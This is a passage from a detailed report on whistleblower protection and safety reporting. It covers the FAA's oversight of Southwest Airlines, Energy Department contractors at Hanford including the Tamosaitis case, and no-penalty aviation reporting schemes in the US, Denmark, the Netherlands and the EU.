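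Under this law, the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates retaliation and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases, to correct it. The office also receives disclosures and can refer them to the head of the agency concerned, which must then investigate and report back in writing. The Special Counsel judges whether the findings are reasonable and sends them to the President and the responsible committees of Congress. A private-sector worker who calls the FAA's hotline has no such right to a published answer.

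FAA employees often make disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel. According to figures from Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner, reported by AVweb, the office had received 178 disclosures from FAA employees since 2007, half of them about aviation safety. It had referred 44 of the safety cases to the Transportation Department, which substantiated all but five. The office refers only disclosures it already thinks are probably right, so this rate can't be applied to all FAA complaints. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that FAA whistleblowers are mostly disgruntled staff.

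Protection against retaliation worked less well for Mary Rose Diefenderfer, whose case the Senate Commerce Committee described in a December 2020 report on aviation safety. As the FAA's principal operations inspector for Alaska Airlines, she found in 1993 that the airline had falsified training records. Three months later the FAA reassigned her. She complained to the Office of Special Counsel and got her post back after an investigation. In 1997 she reported more falsified records and airplanes flying with known defects, and the FAA removed her again. She left in November 1999.

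On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing 88 people. Investigators blamed a part of the tail controls that had worn out for lack of lubrication. Diefenderfer had warned about the airline's maintenance, though the committee does not say she reported that particular part.

### The April 2008 hearing and the penalty

An internal FAA review had found by April 2007 that Gawadzinski was complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. In February 2008 James Oberstar, chairman of the House transportation committee, asked the inspector general to investigate the FAA's handling of the inspectors' complaints. On March 6 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty against the airline.

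Boutris and Peters testified before Oberstar's committee on April 3. They said the FAA treated airlines as its customers, a term that came from the agency's official policy. Its "Customer Service Initiative," started in 2003, defined its customers as the people and companies asking it for certificates and other services. "I think we all know who the customer is," Peters said, according to The Washington Times (2008). "It's the person sitting in the seat." Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that Gawadzinski still worked for the agency but no longer made safety decisions.

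The inspector general's report, published in June, largely confirmed the two inspectors' account. It described an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and the airline, and attributed the problems to missing controls as well as one man's conduct. When Southwest made its disclosure in 2007, the FAA had not completed 21 key inspections of the airline in at least five years, and headquarters had no system to alert it to the missed inspections.

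Southwest contested the penalty and settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, or about $125 for each flight without the inspection. The amount would double if the airline did not make agreed improvements. FlightGlobal reported that the airline had agreed to 13 improvements to its procedures, organization and training, with deadlines over the next year. The settlement was the FAA's second-largest airline fine, after a $9.5 million penalty in 1987 that Eastern Airlines never fully paid because it went bankrupt (ABC13).

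### Reforms from 2008 to 2012

The FAA accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations. From May 2008, a manager in the local FAA office had to sign each voluntary disclosure before the agency accepted it, and confirm the repair before closing the disclosure. The FAA also began writing a rule, which took effect in 2011, barring former inspectors for two years from representing any airline they had inspected.

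The FAA refused to rotate supervisory inspectors among airlines. It objected that families would have to move, and estimated the cost at $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. The inspector general suggested a cheaper approach of looking for overly close relationships during routine evaluations and reassigning only the inspectors concerned.

The last recommendation was for an independent office, reporting to the head of the FAA or the deputy, to investigate safety issues that employees raised. The FAA instead offered the Safety Issues Report System, an internal channel it had opened on April 30. Between the hearings and late June, employees raised 24 issues, 18 of them by emailing Sabatini directly. The inspector general called the FAA's response "unacceptable" because the new system added a step to an internal process that already did not work.

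In December 2008 the FAA created an Office of Audit and Evaluation. A 2010 FAA order let the office receive reports from FAA staff and from employees of airlines and other certificate holders. They could report violations, gross misconduct by FAA employees, or "acts or omissions that pose a high level of risk to aviation safety." An airline mechanic could therefore report a serious danger even if it broke no rule. The order also prohibited retaliation against anyone who contacted the office, but an internal FAA order cannot make an airline rehire a mechanic. He would have to seek reinstatement under AIR21, which may not cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

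The office was less independent than the inspector general had wanted. It reported to the FAA's chief counsel, borrowed investigators from other departments, and could not decide whether a safety concern was technically correct. The department responsible for the subject decided that, and it might be the one the employee was complaining about. In 2012 Congress required an independent office for whistleblowers' safety disclosures, as FAA's *The Office of Audit and Evaluation* (2014) records, and the existing office took on the role. It now reports to the FAA Administrator.

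### The same FAA office, ten years later

By 2018 Southwest and the FAA office that oversees it were in trouble again, which directly tested the reforms. That January the FAA learned that the airline was giving pilots inaccurate figures for their airplanes' weight and balance, which affect takeoff and landing. Southwest made a voluntary disclosure the next month.

The program still required an airline to stop the violation immediately. But according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), FAA inspectors kept accepting reports while the weight errors continued. Southwest made more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds. The FAA closed its investigation without a penalty.

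The manager's signature that the FAA began requiring in 2008 could stop an inspector from acting alone, but it was little use here because FAA managers knew about the errors and went along with the arrangement. They did so because Southwest's own analysis rated the risk as low. Unlike in the usual dispute over a hazard report, the rule had plainly been broken, and the airline's defense was that there was no hazard. Inspectors who objected could rely on the law without having to win an argument about risk.

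The second problem concerned 88 used airplanes that Southwest had bought, mostly from foreign carriers. People the FAA had authorized to check the airplanes on its behalf approved 71 of them on the day Southwest applied, although the process normally takes three to four weeks. A later review of the paperwork found 360 previously unknown major repairs. By October 2019 Southwest had physically inspected 39 of the airplanes and found undocumented, improper or unverifiable repairs on 24, which had made more than 150,000 flights. The FAA had given the airline until July 2020 to finish the inspections.

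On October 24, 2019, the director of the Office of Audit and Evaluation asked the FAA Administrator to act immediately on the remaining 49 airplanes and raised the possibility of suspending their certificates. The office was doing what reformers had wanted from it in 2008. The FAA asked Southwest for more risk assessments and let the airplanes keep flying. The Senate committee wrote that Steve Dickson, the former Delta executive who then ran the FAA, had refused to ground them. The Transportation Department later attributed the decision to an official who left in 2021, but Dickson did not leave until 2022.

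Four more whistleblowers took these and other complaints about Southwest to the Office of Special Counsel. The department substantiated most of the complaints, according to the Special Counsel's *Letter to the President* (2022). The department found that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the local office's work between 2018 and 2020 and had failed to support inspectors whom the airline tried to intimidate. It did not substantiate the whistleblowers' allegation that Southwest had influenced the inspector general's 2020 report.

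The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation had carried out the investigation, so the agency was in effect examining itself. Its findings were nevertheless severe, but they came late. The Special Counsel had referred the case to Secretary Elaine Chao, who left office in January 2021, and did not close it until July 2022. By then Southwest had agreed to pay $200,000 over the weight errors, with another $3.72 million deferred while it made corrections.

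The limit on inspectors moving to airlines had also left gaps. The Senate committee found that an FAA senior manager who retired in 2016 had become Southwest's senior director of regulatory compliance. An FAA manager who oversaw the airline said the two were still friends. A two-year bar would have expired in 2018 and does not address friendships. Another retired manager, whom a witness in 2008 had accused of ordering the destruction of notes, became an executive at the company that did the deficient review of the used airplanes.

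### Whether FAA employees trust the new office

The Senate committee heard from 57 whistleblowers over twenty months, many of them FAA employees. It concluded that the FAA still retaliated against people who reported safety problems, and that the Office of Audit and Evaluation often sent complaints back to the department they were about. Many of the 57 said they had gone to Congress because they did not trust the office. Documents showed that one of its investigators had boasted to a colleague in 2014 about going after whistleblowers and getting them fired, and the investigator was still a manager at the FAA in 2020.

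People who trusted the office had less reason to contact the committee, so these accounts cannot show how widespread the distrust was. The committee also received fewer than half of the documents it requested, and it blamed the Transportation Department for the gap.

Congress responded in December 2020, in the same act that extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers. It ordered the FAA to appoint a whistleblower ombudsman, rename the office, and have it investigate retaliation as well as safety complaints. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) reviewed the results at the FAA's request. It found that the office's own investigations met professional standards, a more favorable assessment than the Senate's. But the Senate's main complaint was about cases that the office sent elsewhere, and the auditors found that the office's reviewers kept no documents to support their conclusions on those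 cases. The FAA had also given the new name only to a sub-office and had not narrowed the director's duties as the law required.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 ordered a peer review of the whistleblower office, according to Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*. The act also let the FAA fine companies that retaliate against aviation whistleblowers. Such fines would not have helped Boutris or Peters, who worked for the FAA.

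## Hanford and the Energy Department's contractors, 1980s to 2026

The Energy Department owns Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, pays the contractors there and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules. A contractor's employee who reports a safety problem to the department is also telling the customer that the project may cost more and finish later. The FAA office in the Southwest Airlines case grew too close to the company it regulated, but the FAA did not own the airline or pay for its work.

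### The waste and the department's three roles

Hanford's reactors produced plutonium for more than forty years. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc.* (2014), they left 53 million gallons of high-level radioactive waste in underground tanks near a river. By some estimates a million gallons have leaked, and the groundwater under 85 square miles is polluted.

The department plans to turn the waste into glass. A treatment plant will mix it with glass-forming materials at very high temperatures and pour the mixture into steel containers to harden. Bechtel National has been building the plant since the early 2000s.

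Before it becomes glass, the waste must pass through tanks that keep it well mixed. If solids settle, plutonium could collect in one place and start a chain reaction, and hydrogen gas could build up. Some parts of the plant must run for 40 years without maintenance, so a tank that mixes badly would be very hard to fix once the plant was running.

Contractors do most of the work at the department's weapons and cleanup sites, where their employees outnumber federal workers six to one, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* (2016). The NRC generally has no authority there. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, gives the Secretary of Energy independent advice but cannot order the department to follow it.

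### Three overlapping protections

Employees of Hanford's contractors had little federal protection in the 1980s. Section 211, the nuclear whistleblower statute, did not cover the Energy Department's contractors until 1992. The department adopted its own rule, 10 CFR 708, at about the same time. In 2013 Congress added a trial program, 41 U.S.C. 4712, to protect employees of federal contractors, and later made it permanent.

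The comparison below draws on *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (U.S. Code) and *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (GAO, 2016).

| | Section 211 | 10 CFR 708 | 2013 contractor law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 180 days | 90 days | 3 years |
| Who investigates | OSHA | The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals | The department's inspector general |
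| Report of a danger that breaks no rule | Uncertain | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Refusal to work | Unlawful practices | Unlawful or dangerous work | Not covered |
| Worker's own lawsuit | After 365 days | No clear right | After 210 days, or if the department denies relief |

Suppose an engineer at the treatment plant thinks a tank will let plutonium settle, although the tank's design meets every requirement. She tells the department, and her employer demotes her. Section 211 might not protect her, but the other two protections expressly cover reports of danger, and the 2013 law is usually the better choice. Under it, she has three years to file a complaint, the inspector general gathers the evidence, and she can later ask for a jury trial.

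If she instead refused to approve the tank because she feared an accident, she would probably have to file her complaint under the department's own rule, 10 CFR 708. She must have asked her employer to remove the danger before refusing, and she must report the danger within 30 days of refusing. The department will dismiss her complaint under this rule if she pursues the same facts under another law.

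Section 211 suits a worker who can point to a violation and wants the Labor Department to decide the case. Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist at Hanford's tank farms, lost her job in 2011 after repeatedly raising nuclear and environmental safety concerns. In 2014 OSHA ordered Washington River Protection Solutions to reinstate her and pay more than $220,000, according to the Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Hanford nuclear facility contractor to reinstate worker fired*. HeraldNet's *Hanford whistleblower settles with contractor* reported that the two sides later settled on undisclosed terms.

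A worker who wins an award under 10 CFR 708, the Energy Department's whistleblower rule for contractor employees, may be unable to collect it. In 1998 a federal court dismissed the suit of a worker whom the department had awarded $300,000, because the rule did not oblige the department to make the contractor pay. The judge called the rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation." The department revised it the next year, but in 2016 GAO found that workers still could not enforce an order. Workers can enforce orders issued under the 2013 law.

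### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing problem

Walter Tamosaitis worked for URS Energy & Construction, Bechtel's subcontractor at the treatment plant. He led a study that identified 28 technical issues in the project, and his team had resolved 27 of them by October 2009. The remaining issue was the design of the mixing system in some of the tanks. Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve it. Bechtel wanted to declare it solved by June and risked losing a $6 million fee if it did not. According to Common Dreams (2015), Bechtel would have split the money with URS.

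Bechtel announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a project meeting and emailed outside consultants, hoping they would object. On July 1, 2010, Bechtel's project director, Frank Russo, wrote to a URS manager: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The manager replied, "He will be gone tomorrow." Russo had attached a message from Energy Department staff that invited him to use it "to accelerate staffing changes."

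The next day URS took Tamosaitis's badge and phone and told him to leave the site. He had supervised a $500 million program, but URS moved him to a basement office with nobody to supervise. By his account, he lost $30,000 to $100,000 a year in bonuses. URS dismissed him in 2013, according to Type Investigations (2014).

He complained to OSHA within a month. OSHA had not decided the case a year later, so in November 2011 he sued in federal court under section 211's kick-out provision. The trial judge dismissed the whole case and also ruled that he had no right to a jury.

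In November 2014 the Ninth Circuit revived Walter Tamosaitis's claim against URS Energy & Construction. The company had conceded that his reports were protected and had led to his removal, but it blamed Bechtel. The judges held that an employer who knowingly carries out a customer's retaliation is liable for it. URS argued that its contract let Bechtel remove any employee it found "incompetent, careless or otherwise objectionable." The court read the last phrase as referring to the quality of someone's work, not to lawful safety complaints. It also noted the URS manager's testimony that he would have protested an order to remove a woman because of her sex.

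The claim against the Energy Department failed because Tamosaitis sued too early. A worker must wait a year after naming a defendant in a Labor Department complaint before suing that defendant in court, and Tamosaitis sued about five weeks before the year had passed for the Energy Department, which he had added to his complaint later. The court did not decide whether the Energy Department could have been liable for its part in his removal.

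The appeals court agreed that section 211 itself does not grant a right to a jury, because it mentions only "an action at law or equity." But the Seventh Amendment preserves juries in lawsuits that resemble the traditional kind and seek money damages. A claim of wrongful transfer resembles a wrongful-dismissal suit, and Tamosaitis wanted compensation for distress and harm to his reputation. The trial judge had reasoned that no jury was necessary because Congress could leave such claims to an agency. The appeals court answered that Congress had also let workers take them to federal court, where the constitutional right applies. Employers have the same right, so a company can demand a jury if it expects local jurors to be sympathetic.

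Tamosaitis's lawyer said this was the first time an appeals court had confirmed nuclear whistleblowers' right to a jury trial (Fletcher, 2015, *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case*). But no jury heard his case. In August 2015 URS paid him $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing, and he agreed to withdraw his complaints.

Because URS conceded that his reports were protected, the courts never examined whether a disagreement about mixing counts as an "alleged violation."

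### The Safety Board's investigation

Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis also wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages. It left his retaliation claim to others and investigated whether the project's culture was endangering safety. The board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found a "chilled atmosphere" and concluded that managers at the department and its contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially when it affected the budget or schedule.

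The project was already tracking the technical issues Tamosaitis raised. The Board was more concerned about the effect of his removal. Many colleagues saw his basement cubicle, where he had no meaningful work, as a constant reminder of what could happen to them.

Another dispute concerned the department's safety standard for how fast radioactive particles fall out of the air, which engineers use to estimate how much radiation an accident could spread. The department told the project to assume one centimeter per second. A Bechtel study in July 2009 found that the right figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, so more particles would stay in the air and reach people downwind. Senior department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study. At a public hearing in October 2010, a nuclear safety expert on the project declined to defend the department's figure. Several witnesses said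 a top department manager reprimanded the expert afterward.

The expert was in effect reporting a hazard, because the project was following the department's instructions. Section 211 protects such testimony. If the expert had made the same criticism in a memo to a manager, only the department's own rule would clearly have protected it, and only if the danger was substantial and specific.

The department had itself reviewed the project's safety culture and reported that most staff did not fear retaliation. The Board pointed out that managers had escorted the employees to their interviews.

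### How the department responded

The Secretary of Energy accepted the Board's recommendation on June 30, 2011, but the Board asked for clarification, and the department did not issue its plan until December (Department of Energy (2011)). The plan included a check on whether other sites had the same problems. Outside experts surveyed workers at five of those sites, and 60 to 78 percent agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation.

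Twelve sites also assessed themselves, but most of the assessments were poorly done. Some surveys asked leading questions, and some participants saw a computer notice that their activity might be monitored. In a separate survey at Savannah River, another former weapons site, only 18 of 97 employees responded. Responses dropped off within hours, after one employee asked whether the folder storing them was really anonymous.

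Similar survey results also led to opposite conclusions. In surveys from 2012 to 2014, 63 to 74 percent of the treatment plant contractor's respondents said they could raise concerns without fear, and the contractor viewed this as positive. In 2014 independent reviewers found that 72 to 80 percent thought management did not tolerate retaliation, and judged that this needed attention. The Safety Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, satisfied that the department had addressed the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019).

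### The 2016 GAO report

Three senators asked GAO whether the department's contractor employees could raise concerns without fear. GAO staff read the files of 87 complaints that workers at ten large sites had filed under 10 CFR 708 between fiscal 2009 and 2014. They also visited Hanford, Savannah River and the Los Alamos laboratory. The ten sites include the department's largest but are not representative of the whole department.

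In a random sample of 30 complete files, 22 workers appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the contractors' responses. One worker lost because her complaint was too vague. When she added detail on appeal, the department treated the detail as a new version of her story. Another worker lost, although the inspector general later confirmed his report that a contractor was changing classified weapons drawings without the proper approval.

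The department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years, in 2005 and 2008. In 2013 it decided that it had no authority to penalize retaliation over nuclear safety, because its policy was not a formal regulation. None of the five Hanford contractors that GAO examined had accepted the 2013 law's protections in their contracts. Department officials argued that the law added little because their own program was robust, but they had never evaluated the law or the program.

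Conditions at some sites appeared worse than the enforcement record suggested. One contractor used a freedom-of-information request to obtain records of an employee's contacts with the department's concerns program, then warned its staff at a meeting not to use the program. The number of concerns its employees raised fell sharply. At Savannah River, a contractor fired the manager of its own concerns program, who alleged that she was fired partly for cooperating with GAO.

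The department also struggled to investigate its contractors. In March 2014 the Secretary's office asked the inspector general to review the firing of Donna Busche, who had worked at the Hanford treatment plant. Two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, claiming legal privilege, although their contracts required them to give government auditors even privileged documents. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion, and the department did not force the companies to comply.

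### Who pays the lawyers

The department generally reimburses a contractor's legal costs in a whistleblower case, usually while the case is pending. The worker pays for a lawyer or gives up a share of any award. Federal law bars the department from paying costs incurred after a judge or agency rules against the contractor on the merits, and the department reviews the other bills for reasonableness.

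These rules encourage contractors to settle, because a contractor that settles before a ruling can often pass the cost on to taxpayers. The 2013 law is stricter and allows reimbursement of a settlement only if the worker had "very little likelihood" of winning. In 2016 the inspector general found that the department had reimbursed three settlements worth more than $1.8 million without evidence of a proper review.

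### Mediation at Hanford

By the early 1990s, several Hanford whistleblower cases had led to years of litigation and bad publicity. The state's environmental director, Christine Gregoire, asked the University of Washington to study the problem, and the university's proposal led to the Hanford Joint Council in 1994. The council had three senior contractor managers, a former whistleblower and two neutral members. The participating companies promised to carry out any recommendation that all the members agreed on.

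Council members from the company side and the advocates' side first investigated together, without trying to assign blame. They looked at both the safety problem and the worker's career, and could bring in independent experts. Meanwhile, the process kept the dispute from escalating, and workers kept their legal rights.

Nearly 100 employees contacted the council before it closed in 2003. According to a University of Washington account of its final report, the council took 40 cases and resolved them all at an average cost of $62,000, while most federal whistleblower cases cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. It closed because the contractor Fluor Hanford withdrew. The Hanford Concerns Council later took over its work. By 2013 the two councils had received about 140 cases, accepted about half and settled all of those, according to *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection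 Systems* (Brock 2013).

Brock chaired the council, which could turn away cases it lacked the tools to resolve, so its perfect record does not show that mediation would have worked in those cases. The cost comparison has the same weakness. Still, the council resolved the safety problem as well as the worker's job dispute, which a retaliation suit cannot do. Voluntary participation was a serious drawback, because the company that most needed outside scrutiny could leave.

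### The position in 2025 and 2026

The department has since fixed some of the problems GAO found. In January 2017 it amended its rules so that it can fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. In 2019 it revised its order on employee concerns programs. By 2026 it had carried out four of the six recommendations, according to GAO's tracking. It never fully evaluated the 2013 law, and it had not finished setting up independent checks on whether workers feel free to speak.

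The department's contractor whistleblower rule, 10 CFR 708, has become less secure. In August 2025 the department removed a provision that encouraged mediation, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Delays Change to Contractor Whistleblower Complaint Procedures* (2025). In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) listed the rule among the regulations that the department could give an expiry date. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* explains that, under this plan, the rules lapse unless the department renews them. The plan exempts the regulation on fines, but those fines punish breaches of the ban on retaliation in 10 CFR 708. If the rule lapsed, the department could no longer impose them, and workers would lose their clearest right to refuse dangerous work. The 2013 law would still protect workers who report dangers.

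Since 2025, under an order from President Trump, the department has also run a program to authorize privately developed test reactors, which can then operate without an NRC license. No single law clearly covers everyone who works on these reactors. The NRC's ban on retaliation applies only where there is an NRC license or an application for one. Section 211 also covers Energy Department contractors that the government has agreed to indemnify for nuclear accidents. The 2013 law applies only where there is a federal contract or grant.

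The department's own whistleblower rule covers only contractors whose work relates directly to a site the department owns or leases. It could therefore protect a technician who reports a danger at a test reactor inside a national laboratory, but probably not one who reports the same danger at an identical reactor on a company's own land. If that company has no federal contract or grant and has not applied to the NRC, the technician may be protected only by section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers reports of dangers to workers but not to people living nearby.

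## No-penalty safety reporting and just culture in aviation, 1976 to 2026

Retaliation laws help workers only after an employer has punished them, and they do little for a worker who made the dangerous mistake. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude knows better than anyone how it happened, but he could lose his license if he reported it, and AIR21 does not protect against that. Aviation regulators therefore developed a second approach, promising in advance not to punish most people who report errors and near misses, including ones they caused themselves.

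### NASA's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

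The FAA created a voluntary reporting program the following April. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized people would be reluctant to trust the program because the agency also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

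The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects reporters' identities. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report, and only then pass urgent hazards to the FAA. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA sends, with the names, to the agencies that investigate them. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

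Suppose a pilot mishears a controller, climbs 400 feet too high and sends NASA a form three days later. The FAA cannot use the form against him, but the controller saw the error on radar, so the agency can still open a case and find that he broke a rule. It will waive the fine or suspension if he meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unqualified to fly. The FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. He must also prove that he sent the report within ten days, which he can do with the identification strip NASA returns to him. The finding can stand even if the penalty is waived, so he may not get a waiver for another violation in the next five years.

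Anyone can report a potential danger to NASA, even one that breaks no rule. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month to organizations that could fix a problem. Earlier reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

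NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports about a hazard is also a poor guide to how common it is, because pilots have an extra reason to file when they suspect that the FAA noticed their mistake.

### The airlines' own programs

The anonymity of NASA's reporting system makes it hard to help a particular pilot who needs more training. Airlines can do this through Aviation Safety Action Programs, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes. The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and a committee with a member from each reviews every report. The members try to reach a decision they can all accept, but if they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides.

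A pilot might report that she entered the wrong weight before takeoff. If the committee accepts her report, it may recommend retraining, and the FAA takes no action against her once she completes it. The retraining should stay out of her personnel file, so the record should not go with her to another airline. If she refuses the training, the committee excludes the report and the FAA can investigate. Since 2018, federal law has required committees to presume that such reports qualify (FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*).

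The committee excludes reckless conduct and most knowing violations. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, controlled substances, substance abuse or deliberate falsification, and the FAA and the airline may use the whole of such a report against the employee. A program like this would therefore not have helped Andrew Siemaszko after his false statements about Davis-Besse. The airline may not base discipline on any other report, even one the committee rejected, but it can still punish the employee using evidence it obtained independently.

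The programs also have weaknesses. An airline can decline to fix a problem the committee identifies, as long as the program's manager records why. Any party can leave the agreement at any time for any reason, and the FAA's guidance is not legally binding. But the committee is a better safeguard than the single FAA inspector who handled Southwest's disclosures in 2007.

A fall in safety reports is hard to interpret. Charter operators filed 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025, fewer than the year before. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but the foundation also planned to check for "reporting fatigue."

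### What happened in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines objected, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen 2007). The prospect of publicity alone seems to have deterred people from reporting.

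In 2000 the head of the Danish controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report safety occurrences. Parliament took up the issue and unanimously changed the law in 2001. Controllers, pilots and others now had to report safety occurrences or risk a fine. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report filed within 72 hours, and anyone who revealed a reporter's identity could be punished. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

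In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 to 980, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). That comparison exaggerates the effect, because most of the 980 reports probably concerned lesser events that nobody had previously collected. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Since both counts start at 15, controllers had probably reported little else before 2001.

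A threefold rise in reported losses of separation is still large, and the losses themselves are unlikely to have tripled in a year. Pilots' reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. But Denmark introduced immunity and compulsory reporting together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

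After early reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, the authority ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported cases among private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Total reporting averaged about 3,700 a year under the new law, so a general reluctance to report probably does not explain the drop.

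In 1998 a Delta Boeing 767 was speeding up for takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors later brought charges over the clearance. The journalist Julian Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that the court found three controllers "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two convictions.

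Incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50 percent during the legal proceedings, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. The evidence for this figure is thin, because it seems to come from the Dutch air traffic service, which had angrily opposed the prosecution, and another SKYbrary document places the fall after the convictions in 2002. The similar drop in Denmark, caused by disclosure, makes the figure more plausible.

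### The 2014 European regulation

A 2003 European directive required every member state to collect reports, but governments carried it out in very different ways. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced it and has applied directly in all member states since November 15, 2015.

Article 2 defines just culture as one in which people "are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions" that match their experience and training, but which does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts." Under Article 4, pilots in command, controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers, ground handlers and some others must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk. They have 72 hours after becoming aware of the event to report it, and their organization then has 72 hours to pass the details to its regulator.

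Article 5 requires organizations and regulators to accept voluntary reports too, including any information "perceived by the reporter as an actual or potential hazard to aviation safety." The engineer who expects an approved bracket to crack after ten years could therefore report it in Europe without alleging a violation, and the regulation does not require her belief to be reasonable.

Article 13 requires the organization to analyze reports, correct the problems it finds and tell employees what it did. Article 15 limits the use of reports to safety purposes and forbids using them to assign blame. It also requires regulators and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance safety reporting against the administration of justice.

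Article 16 prohibits employers from subjecting employees to "any prejudice" on the basis of information in a report, whether they made the report or a colleague's report mentions them. It also requires each organization to consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules explaining how it will apply just culture, and each country to designate a body to which employees can complain. Article 21 leaves the penalties to national law.

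These protections do not apply to willful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and the conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness is far from meeting this second test.

The European regulation is much vaguer than the American statutes about what a punished employee can win. It does not guarantee reinstatement or back pay, or specify how much an employee must prove about the employer's motives. It does protect engineers who report hazards that break no law, which the American statutes may not, but those engineers may depend on national law for a remedy.

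### A controller reports her own near miss

Agnes Moravec is a fictional air traffic controller in a member state that applies the regulation without adding to it. At noon on a Monday she confuses two flights with similar call signs and clears one to climb through the other's altitude. The airplanes pass two miles apart, but the required minimum is five. Nobody is hurt, and she must report the event by noon on Thursday.

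The controller files her report on Tuesday. Only the staff who handle reports may see her name, unless the investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary, and the national database must not contain it. Her employer sends the details to the regulator by Friday. If the employer's analysis reveals a safety risk, it must send the regulator any preliminary results within 30 days of her report and normally finish the analysis within three months. The employer might persuade the airlines to change the call signs, which would help every controller who handles those flights.

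Her employer may not demote her on the basis of her report, but it may still want to retrain her before she returns to the radar screen. Danish practice allows retraining, limits on a controller's duties and even decertification if their purpose is safety and not punishment. The difference can be hard to see from outside, since Delta also presented its removal of Karlene Petitt from flying as a safety measure. If the employer also has radar recordings, it could argue that it is relying on those instead of her report. The American airline programs expressly allow discipline based on independent evidence, but the European regulation does not settle whether employers may do this.

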